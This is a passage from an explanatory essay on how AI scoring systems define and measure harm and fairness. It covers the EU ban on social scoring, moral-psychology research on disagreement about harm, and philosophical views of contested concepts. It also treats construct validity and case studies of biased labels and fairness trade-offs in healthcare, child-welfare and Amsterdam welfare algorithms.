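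Many scores remain legal, though the same kind of score can be illegal in another setting. A bank may assess borrowers from relevant financial data, and an insurer may adjust premiums according to how someone drives, if the change is proportionate to the risk. Passengers may rate their drivers, unless someone feeds the ratings into a wider AI assessment that meets the other conditions for prohibition.

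A scheme that offers only rewards could also fall under the ban, which FPF notes may cover preferential treatment, such as giving some people priority for housing. If Bologna used AI to award discounts at unrelated businesses for recycling and taking the bus, a court might have to decide whether residents without the discounts had received unfavourable treatment.

The article doesn't define good behaviour. The Commission says that scoring can help to "steer good behaviour" and doesn't treat that aim as suspicious. The first test limits the use of a score outside its original context, and an office can apply it without deciding whether loud music is wrong. This makes it useful in a society where people disagree about conduct. In an AI version of Meritown, the test would rule out lower heating bills for volunteers, whatever anyone thinks of volunteering, if being denied the lower bills counts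 as unfavourable treatment.

The second test can't avoid the disagreement in the same way. To decide whether a £200 fine is out of proportion to Ben's music, someone has to judge how serious the music is. Ben will probably think it trivial, and a neighbour who has to get up at five may not. The ban leaves that judgement to regulators and courts, who can at least look at one case at a time and hear both sides.

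Authorities have had powers to enforce the EU's ban on social scoring since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found no announced action under it. Regulators had already dealt with similar systems under older laws. The Dutch tax administration, for example, kept a register of people it suspected of fraud, using data from its own files, other public authorities and third parties. The country's data protection authority found the register unlawful because the tax administration had no legal basis for it and had not defined its purpose clearly enough.

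## Why people disagree, and whether one definition could be correct

If Ben challenged a £200 fine in court, he and his neighbour might agree about how loud the music was and when it stopped, but still disagree about how bad it was. Psychologists have competing explanations for such disagreements, and philosophers ask whether one side could be right.

### One moral concern or several

According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, people have several basic moral concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt and Graham think that evolution prepares the mind to learn all five, and that each culture then develops them in its own way. Ben's neighbour might object to the music because it keeps her awake (care), because everyone else follows the rules (fairness) or because Ben is defying the landlord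 (authority).

On the questionnaire researchers use to measure the foundations, liberals tend to score higher on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports the same pattern but adds that people exaggerate it. When participants answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would, the gaps were larger than the real ones.

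According to Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray's theory of dyadic morality, harm is central to every moral judgement. On their view, people judge an act to be wrong when they see an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim, and the more harm they see, the more wrong the act seems. "Dyadic" refers to the pair of agent and victim. People see this harm intuitively, so it need not be something that a doctor or an accountant could confirm. For example, a person who condemns flag burning is showing loyalty according to moral foundations theory, but according to the dyadic theory she sees the flag, or the nation it stands for, as a victim.

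Schein and Gray also think the process runs in reverse, so that people who already consider an act wrong tend to see a victim. This is a problem for anyone who measures harm by asking people about it. If Ben's neighbour disapproves of how he lives, she may sincerely report more harm from his music than from equally loud music played by a tenant she likes. The office's measure of harm would then partly measure disapproval.

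Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* that the five foundations overlap too much to be separate mechanisms. In one analysis of the questionnaire, loyalty and authority correlated at 0.88, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The questions about loyalty had an average correlation of only 0.54 with loyalty itself. This comparison is slightly unfair, since answers to a single question are noisier than a score that combines several, but 0.88 is still high. They also object that the questions favour conservative examples. Conservatives care more about obeying preachers and the police, while liberals care more about obeying environmentalists.

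Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto had already answered some of these criticisms on the blog of SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists. They accuse Gray's group of testing a modest claim, that harm is the most important moral concern, and then announcing a stronger one, that it is the only concern. They say they never claimed the foundations were completely separate. They also point out that the studies had only 79 to 111 participants each and counted political moderates as conservatives, which would make a real difference between left and right harder to detect. But they accept that judgements about harm are the most common kind, at least in Western cultures.

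A contributor to The Psychologist doubts that evidence from Americans could establish a universal theory. Gray's group explains one Hindu dietary rule as a way of protecting a relative from harm, but other rules about spiritual purity may have no such explanation.

Some of the disagreement between left and right seems to come from group loyalty as well as values. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* describes two studies that varied which group the questions concerned. Conservatives gave more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity even when the questions concerned political moderates, as moral foundations theory predicts. But in one study, conservatives cared more than liberals about harm when the questions concerned conservatives.

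### Who seems vulnerable

Haidt, Graham and Ditto also complained that, even if everyone cares about harm, the dyadic theory leaves unexplained why liberals and conservatives see it in different places. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), including Gray, attribute the difference to people's different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm, mistreatment and victimisation.

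*Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026) reports on twelve studies with more than 6,000 participants in total. Most of the work concerned four clusters of possible victims.

| Cluster | Examples | Who sees it as more vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| The Environment | Coral reefs, rainforests | Liberals |
| The Othered | Immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | Liberals |
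| The Powerful | Police officers, chief executives | Conservatives |
| The Divine | God, the Bible | Conservatives |

The researchers chose these clusters because they fit current American arguments, and they don't claim that the mind contains four such categories. Dolan (2026) describes the individual studies in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*. In one study, 932 people rated three possible victims from each cluster and judged real situations in which someone had mistreated those victims. A sample of 1,832 religious Americans showed the same political pattern, and so did 403 people who read only abstract definitions of the clusters that didn't mention immigrants or police.

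Liberals and conservatives ranked the possible victims in much the same order. Even people on the far right rated immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. But liberals saw a larger gap between the most and least vulnerable groups than conservatives did. Manne's summary that conservatives view all these groups as equally vulnerable is therefore slightly overstated.

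The team also asked 484 people for their opinions on eight political issues and tested whether their vulnerability ratings or their moral foundations predicted those opinions better. The vulnerability ratings added information that the foundations did not provide, and they predicted opinions much better on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups. In another study, the ratings predicted which real charities 186 people chose to support.

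All of these results are correlations, so the moral judgement may have come first, leading people who think an act wrong to look for a victim. In an experiment that addresses this problem, 506 participants read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. One group wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable, another wrote about how the homeless person might be, and a third only read the story. Participants who wrote about the executive judged the refusal less wrong, and those who wrote about the homeless person judged it more wrong. So thinking about someone's vulnerability can change a moral judgement, although the writing task may also have worked by making participants feel more sympathy.

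Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, suggested to Manne that messages about vulnerability could change how people judge divisive issues. The housing office could use the same effect to skew a survey about fines. The average answer would probably differ depending on whether the survey opened with Ana's lost shifts or the landlord's repair bills, even though the fines would be the same.

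A defender of moral foundations can reply that beliefs about vulnerability don't replace the foundations just because they predict opinions better. The comparison may also have been uneven, because a question about how vulnerable transgender people are is much closer to an opinion on transgender rights than a general question about loyalty is. Differences in beliefs about vulnerability also need explaining. Some people think the Bible can be mistreated and others think it is just a book, and a strong concern for purity or authority could explain the difference.

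In the earlier draft of their work, Womick and colleagues answer the charge of emptiness by making it against moral foundations theory. The theory's questionnaire measures concern for purity by asking for judgements about sex and religion, and the theory then uses that concern to explain those judgements. The researchers think assumptions of vulnerability avoid this circularity because they are beliefs about the world and have no moral content. That is only partly true of their questions, which asked about "mistreatment" as well as harm. To mistreat someone is to treat them wrongly, so anyone who rates vulnerability to mistreatment has already made a moral judgement.

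If the theory is even partly right, some arguments about fines are arguments about who would suffer most from them. The housing office could investigate this by tracking how tenants fare after a fine. The samples were American and mostly white, though, so tenants elsewhere may be divided in different ways.

### How ideas of harm expand

People's ideas of harm also change over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology had for decades been broadening its concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. He called this concept creep. A concept can spread to new kinds of case, as when people began to apply "bullying" to behaviour in offices and online as well as in schools. It can also spread to milder cases, so that one unkind remark counts as bullying. Haslam thought this could be both good and bad. A broader concept may draw attention to suffering that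 people used to ignore, or it may lead them to treat ordinary upsets as injuries.

Later tests support some of this. Haslam and colleagues searched large collections of psychology articles and found that several harm-related words had come to appear in a wider range of contexts. But in 2023 they tested whether "anxiety" and "depression" had spread to milder cases, and found instead that the words used near these two terms had become more severe between 1970 and 2018.

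Experiments by David Levari and colleagues, published in 2018, suggest one reason why a concept might expand. They showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked which were blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces and for unethical research proposals.

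If tenants react this way, loud parties could become less common while the number of noise complaints stays the same, because people would start to complain about quieter parties. The office might conclude that its fines had failed and raise them.

### What raters disagree about

Developers of AI systems often collect judgements of harm from paid raters and average them. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied the disagreement that averaging hides. They had 100 people in the United States rate the harm of the same 150 prompts that someone might send to a chatbot, using a scale from 0 to 100, which produced 15,000 ratings. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children marked the top.

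Li and colleagues used a language model to write graded versions of thousands of requests, from harmless to plainly harmful, and chose more from the middle of the range. The raters disagreed most about requests of medium to high harm. One was a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm, which could come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Because their set contains so many borderline requests, it doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary ones.

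The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance, or spread, in the ratings. Prompts involving crime, self-harm or danger to children tended to get higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm. The raters' traits, such as education, politics and moral values, explained 2.3% of the variance, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits.

The raters' share of the variance is low partly because of the study's design, so these figures don't show that it hardly matters who does the rating. Suppose Ana rates three prompts at 10, 50 and 90, and Ben rates them at 20, 60 and 100. Ben's ratings are always ten points higher, but that gap accounts for only about 2% of the variance because the prompts differ so much. If the prompts were more alike, and Ana rated them at 40, 50 and 60 and Ben at 50, 60 and 70, the same gap would account for 27%. Li and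 colleagues chose prompts from the whole range of harm, so differences between prompts were bound to be much larger than differences between people.

Raters with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings. Those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. The result for liberals is surprising, because Melanie McGrath, Haslam and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans with broader concepts of harm tended to be more liberal. Perhaps the task explains the difference, since someone can think self-harm is very serious and still see little harm in asking about it.

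The researchers then tested whether AI models could predict an individual's ratings. When given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. With average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. A written summary of the person's values helped less than their ratings. A chatbot could use such predictions to answer two users differently. The housing office is less able to do this because Ben and his neighbour have to live with the same music.

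The wording of the question also matters. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to rate the harm of AI-generated images from 0 to 4 by answering two questions, "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" Every demographic group gave higher ratings on the second question. The gap was wider for men (0.77 for themselves against 1.13 for others) than for women (0.98 against 1.21), and wider for white raters than for Black raters. Sexual and gender-related images don't fully explain the difference between women's and men's ratings, which remained after the researchers removed those images.

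Wang and colleagues call the two results harm to self and harm to others, but to answer the second question, raters had to guess at other people's opinions. A rater might think an image would upset many viewers without damaging any of them. The raters' comments also show that they judged different things. Some treated a badly drawn face as disturbing, and others as a technical fault. Harm ratings tended to be higher when comments used the language of purity, and both psychological theories can explain this. Haidt would take it as a sign that purity is a concern separate from harm, and Gray as a sign that people see impurity as harmful.

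Neither team checked whether any prompt or image went on to hurt someone. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found the same gap between scores and actual harm throughout the field. They point out that halving a system's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm it does. Only 36 of the tests distinguished between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions.

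A rating also doesn't include a baseline. If 100 tenants rate the harm of a £200 fine at 70 on average, the office learns that they think badly of it. To find out how much the fine harmed Ana, the office would still have to estimate how she would have done without it.

### Does disagreement show that nobody is right?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes. On this view, one judgement about Ben's music could be correct even if everyone in the building rejected it. In a well-known argument against realism, the philosopher J. L. Mackie pointed out in 1977 that moral codes vary widely between societies and periods. If moral facts existed, most of those societies would have perceived them badly. Mackie thought it more likely that people approve of the way of life they already have. For example, they approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the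 other way round.

This is an argument about the best explanation, so it can make realism less likely but can't refute it. Realists reply that disagreement alone proves little, since people argued for centuries about whether the earth moves even though there was a correct answer throughout. Mackie expected this reply and thought scientific disputes were different because they come from a lack of evidence. But many moral disputes also involve mistakes about facts, and people have a stronger motive to deceive themselves about morality than about planets. Ben, for example, is £200 better off if his music counts as trivial.

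The research on vulnerability gives realists some support. One tenant may think a landlord can easily absorb unpaid rent, while another thinks one missed payment would ruin him. They could share a moral principle and still disagree about evicting someone because they disagree about the landlord's finances. Nobody can test how much disagreement would remain if everyone were well informed and impartial. Realists expect little, and their opponents expect a lot.

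Even if realists are right that one definition of harm is correct, a designer who wants to build it into a system may not know which one it is. Philosophers who study harm have spent years on the question and still disagree about whether Batman harms Robin by keeping some golf clubs. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, thought that a person should lose confidence in a belief if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to suspect a mistake in his thinking than in her own. A realist who follows Sidgwick would treat the office's definition as a hypothesis and keep the records needed to revise it. She would also need a separate argument for enforcing it, because being right about harm doesn't give her authority over Ben.

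Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a standard, such as that of a culture. Gilbert Harman compared this to motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat but moving relative to the track, and neither description is more correct. On this view, a city of late-night musicians and a village of early risers could define nuisance differently without either being mistaken.

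Relativism is less useful within a single building. If "harmful" means harmful by Ben's standards when he uses the word and by his neighbour's standards when she does, both may be right, and it is hard to say what they disagree about. The office still has to decide whether to fine him. It could use the group's standard, but Ana belongs to the building, a night shift and perhaps a church, and these groups may have different standards. If harm is defined by the majority's standard, a tenant who thinks the majority is wrong about harm is mistaken by definition, but reformers have sometimes turned out to be right.

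### Values with no common unit

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought that people disagree partly because there are many real values and they conflict. In a 1958 lecture he argued that liberty, equality and other genuine aims can't all be fully achieved together, so any society has to give some of them up. This view, value pluralism, differs from relativism because the losing value is still a value for everybody. A judge who chooses justice over mercy has lost something, even if she chose well. A pluralist could allow a designer to adopt any of several reasonable definitions, but would expect her to admit what each leaves out.

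Some pluralists also deny that values share a unit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose a housing officer thinks that neither fining Ben (which recovers two weeks' rent but lowers his well-being by one point) nor warning him (which recovers one week's rent and doesn't lower his well-being) is better. If the two options were equally good, a fine that recovered 2.1 weeks' rent and lowered his well-being by the same point would have to be better than the warning. She may well deny that this fine is better, in which case the original options were not equally good.

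A single score can't express her judgement, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If the fine and the warning both score 1, the improved fine scores 1.1 and beats the warning. The office could instead accept any exchange rate between half a week and two weeks of rent for a point of well-being, and rank one option above another only if it wins at every rate in that range. The original fine beats the warning only when the rate is below one week, and the improved fine only when it is below 1.1 weeks. In each comparison, neither option wins at every rate, so the system would return both to the officer.

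Critics reply that people reveal an exchange rate whenever they choose. On this view, if the officer picks the warning, she must value a point of Ben's well-being at a week's rent or more. But she may have chosen without any number in mind, and she might reasonably choose differently for another tenant in the same position. Raz thought that refusing certain trades is part of what some values are, so a person who would sell a friendship at the right price has not understood friendship.

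Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks that such options are still comparable. She calls them "on a par", meaning very different in kind but similar in importance. Careers in law and philosophy might be on a par for someone who could do both. Chang thinks that a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option and so help decide what sort of life she has. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, apply her idea to the design of AI systems. They point out that Chang had in mind one person weighing her own options, whereas a system affects people with different interests and unequal power. When the office decides what Ana's well-being is worth in rent, it can't make a commitment for her in the way that she can commit herself to a career.

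### Arguing about the word itself

The British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that competent speakers will always dispute the proper use of some words. His examples of these "essentially contested concepts" included art, democracy and social justice. People use each of these words to praise an achievement with several parts, and they can reasonably weigh the parts differently or revise their standards as circumstances change. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. To distinguish such disputes from simple confusion, Gallie added that all sides must look back to a shared example, and that their rivalry should plausibly help preserve or develop what was good in it.

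"Good behaviour" fits Gallie's description fairly well. "Efficiency" fits only in part, because economists can give the Pareto principle and the Kaldor-Hicks test separate names and then argue about which one matters. "Harm" doesn't meet Gallie's conditions as he wrote them, because it is a term of condemnation rather than praise and has no obvious original example. It is still contested in the looser sense that competent users keep disagreeing about it and have reasons for doing so.

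Gallie's view would let the office adopt a working definition of good behaviour, as a referee has to apply some version of the rules. The office should expect sensible people to reject that definition, and it shouldn't treat them as confused. But a long dispute with reasons on both sides may still have a correct answer. In 1800 people argued at length about whether slavery was just, and few would now say that both sides had a reasonable grasp of justice.

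David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) argue instead that two people can mean different things by a word and still have a real disagreement, because they disagree about how people should use it. They call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two people argue about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. They agree about how fast he ran and what he won, so no further fact about the horse would settle the matter. People who argue about whether waterboarding is torture may also agree about exactly what the interrogators did, but the stakes are much higher because the word affects what a government may do next.

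Ben and his neighbour may be negotiating in the same way. If the office fines tenants only for harm, Ben has a reason to call his music annoying, and his neighbour has a reason to call it harmful. Some concept creep may also happen this way, when people extend a word to cover a problem they want others to take more seriously.

The office could follow Bradley's advice to drop the word "harm", and ask only which noises deserve which penalties. That would settle some arguments faster. But the neighbour may also want Ben to accept that he harmed her, and a table of penalties would not give her that.

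### Where to draw the line

Even people who share a definition may not know where it stops applying. Philosophers illustrate this with a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, it is hard to say when the sand stops being a heap. Dobbe and colleagues compare three views of this puzzle and the kind of feedback each encourages designers to seek.

| View | Is there a right number of grains? | Feedback it encourages |
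|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, though nobody may know it | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No, and more information would not reveal one | Letting people refuse the system |
| Semantic indeterminism | It depends on what a community agrees to call a heap | Checking that outcomes are fair between groups |

Suppose the office treats noise as harmful after three complaints in a month. An epistemicist would say that a correct number exists and that better data could bring the office closer to it. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe and observing it may require surveillance. A neighbour afraid of Ben will not complain, and a microphone in the corridor would create a new grievance.

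Someone who thinks no correct number exists might support tenants who refuse to have their complaints counted. Refusal can stop a bad system, but Dobbe and colleagues doubt that it can produce a fairer one unless people also say what they want instead. Under the third view, the residents could settle on three complaints by agreement. They might also agree that the rule should be fair to young and old tenants, and then find that they mean different things by "fair".

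Dobbe and colleagues conclude that designers need all three kinds of feedback, along with a way for people to object to the rule itself. They separate uncertainty, where a standard exists and a system could learn it, from indeterminacy, where people have not yet settled on one. If the tenants have no shared standard of noise, years of surveys will only give the office a more precise average of conflicting views. The tenants would have to talk to one another and decide on a standard. Those with free evenings would probably have the most influence, which would put Ana at a disadvantage because she works nights.

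## How a definition becomes a label and a threshold

Suppose the tenants meet and agree that noise is harmful if it repeatedly keeps a neighbour awake. The office still can't put that definition directly into its software. Staff have to choose a proxy for lost sleep, mark the harmful cases in old files, write a rule or train a model to pick out similar cases, and set a threshold. The meaning of "harmful" can shift at any of these steps without anyone deciding to change it.

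### Checking a measure against the idea

In social science, a "construct" is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as harm, medical need or how good a teacher is. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure, and they recommend checking every measure for reliability and validity.

A reliable measure gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and one New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching probably didn't improve that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It added up a claimant's wages over one-month periods that started on the date of her claim, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn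 £2,000 a month. The developers could have found the error by starting the period on a different day and checking whether the income changed.

A measure can also be reliable but wrong. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do, so the average of thousands of men's answers would be steady but too high. Similarly, a flat with thin walls will attract too many complaints every month for the noise its tenants make.

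Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures the intended idea. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, which the table applies to the housing office's count of complaints.

| Aspect | What to check | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the results look plausible | Ben's flat, with its loud music, should get more complaints than Chi's |
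| Content validity | Whether the measure covers the whole idea and nothing else | The count misses neighbours who lie awake and never complain |
| Convergent validity | Whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same idea | Flats with many complaints should also show high readings on a sound meter |
| Discriminant validity | Whether it picks up some other idea by accident | Complaints may partly show how much neighbours dislike a tenant |
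| Predictive validity | Whether it predicts related facts that the measure leaves out | People next to flats with many complaints should ask to move more often |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether it supports well-founded beliefs about the idea | If poor sleep damages health, people near those flats should be ill more often |
| Consequential validity | What happens when an organisation uses it | The office may fine tenants whose neighbours complain easily |

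Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and admit that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry. The last row, on consequences, is the most debatable, since a thermometer doesn't become less accurate when a doctor misuses it. Jacobs and Wallach include consequences because a measure can change how people understand the idea being measured. After years of counting complaints, for example, the staff may come to think that noise is harmful only if somebody complains.

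No single measure can satisfy everyone if people dispute the idea being measured, so Jacobs and Wallach want designers to state which version they are using. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, treat this as a separate step between naming an idea and devising a score. They argue that people who build fairness tests for generative AI often skip this step, and so their scores misrepresent the unfairness they are meant to measure.

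### Medical cost as a label for need

To train a model, an organisation needs past cases marked with the right answer, which developers call the label. The model learns to predict the label, whether or not it matches the idea it is meant to represent. Designers often choose a label because it is already on file, as the team at CarCorp did when it fell back on credit scores.

The best-known example of a bad label comes from American healthcare, where commercial software helps health systems choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help. The designers assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and used future medical costs as the label for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such system, in which patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for consideration. According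 to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles might qualify if a doctor agreed.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their actual health. Among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

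Suppose Ana and Chi have equally severe diabetes. Ana can't take time off for appointments, so her care costs £2,000 a year, while Chi's costs £5,000. Software that predicts both figures perfectly will still rank Chi above Ana. A developer who checked only the predictions' accuracy would find nothing wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the actual models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with illness, which the label had left out.

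Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also retrained the software to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec. Developers can now compare possible labels before building a whole system. In a later test, researchers used data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to work out which of chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs would be the least biased label.

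The original finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats this limit from the study. Even the better label, a count of illnesses, doesn't show how much each patient would benefit from extra appointments. A very ill patient can gain little from them while a healthier patient gains a lot. A programme meant to do the most good would need to estimate that benefit for each patient.

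### Removal from home as a label for maltreatment

Medical cost at least comes from outside the software company. But when an agency uses its own decisions as labels, the model may also learn the agency's habits.

Allegheny County, which scores homeless people for housing, also scores reports of child abuse and neglect. When someone phones in a report, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county data such as earlier reports, jail records and use of public services. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

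The county wants to prevent maltreatment, but much of it happens in private and goes unrecorded, while removals are always recorded. Removal depends on what caseworkers and judges decide as well as on what parents do. Suppose two children are equally neglected, and caseworkers remove only the one whose mother has no relatives nearby to help. A model trained to predict removals will rate isolated mothers as a greater danger to their children.

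Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018) for treating poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county's data includes poor families who use public mental health care but not richer families who pay for private therapy. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2022 that following the scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The screeners, who often disagreed with the score, brought the gap down to 9%. In early 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

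Defenders of the label can point out that removal is a serious event and that a court reviews it. Other available labels, such as a caseworker's finding that a report was true, also depend on the agency. The tool's designers compared the scores with hospital records and found that high-scoring children were more likely to need treatment for injuries. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is evidence of predictive validity, since injuries were not the label. It supports using the score to find children in physical danger, but is weaker support for using it in cases of neglect, which often leaves no injury.

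The designers also reported that racial disparities in the county's decisions fell after the tool arrived. They compared screeners who had the tool with screeners before they had it, whereas the Carnegie Mellon study compared screeners who had the tool with the tool alone. Both results could be true, because screeners and software together could be fairer than either would be separately.

Oregon stopped using a similar tool in 2022. Allegheny County was still using its own when the Associated Press reported the federal scrutiny.

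### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair scoring system. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's attempt to do better with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications.

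Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people and find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid have to repay the money.

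The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. The label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city took it from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that those files covered only people somebody had already chosen to investigate, and that the city admitted staff had to use their own judgement when labelling the files. If staff had been harder on one group, the model could learn the same bias.

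The city tested for this and found in May 2022 that the model was almost twice as likely to flag applicants wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely if they were men. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants and less to others among applications that deserved investigation, and did the opposite among applications that didn't. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost equal shares of wrongful flags, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

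The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed the project even though the city had accepted some of its advice, including leaving out age. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

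In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Some of this reversal may be chance, since the pilot was small. The official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model, marks it "Out of use" but still lists equal treatment and better accuracy among its advantages.

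The people involved disagree about what went wrong. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, thinks no adjustment could have justified the system, and asks why the city doesn't search for people who are entitled to welfare and haven't applied. Berkers has a fair point, because a biased model could still be better than a more biased caseworker. But by the end of the pilot, Smart Check no longer had a clear enough advantage over the caseworkers to justify its risks. De Zwart's proposal would use similar data for a different objective, and a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary letter instead of an unnecessary investigation.

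### Why the definitions of fairness conflict

Amsterdam also had to define fairness before it could test for it. Lighthouse Reports obtained the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which look very different depending on the fairness measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
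| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off. Among people whose applications were sound, however, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged, and an innocent applicant would probably care more about this comparison.

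The gap between 29% and 70% comes from the base rates, the share of each group whose applications deserved investigation. The published percentages imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications, so even when a large part of them were wrongly flagged, they made up a modest share of all non-Dutch applicants.

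Different base rates also make some definitions of fairness incompatible. Let p be the base rate, t the share of real cases that a system flags, and f the share of innocent people that it flags. The share of flags that are wrong is then:

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp]

Suppose the housing office scores two groups of 100 tenants each. In each group it flags 80% of the tenants who will cause serious noise and 20% of those who won't.

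| | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Innocent tenants flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |

Innocent tenants have the same chance of being flagged in either group, which seems fair, but half of the flags in group B are wrong compared with a fifth in group A, which seems unfair. To reduce the share of wrong flags in group B to 20%, the office would have to make f one sixteenth of t there, compared with a quarter in group A, so the two groups would no longer have the same error rates. The office can satisfy both definitions only if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes of one kind or the other.

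The mathematics shows that the gaps can't all reach zero, but a more accurate model could shrink several of them together. Lighthouse Reports goes beyond this when it states that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. Trade-offs did appear in Amsterdam, where reweighting by nationality widened the gap in false discovery rates and made the model less fair to parents.

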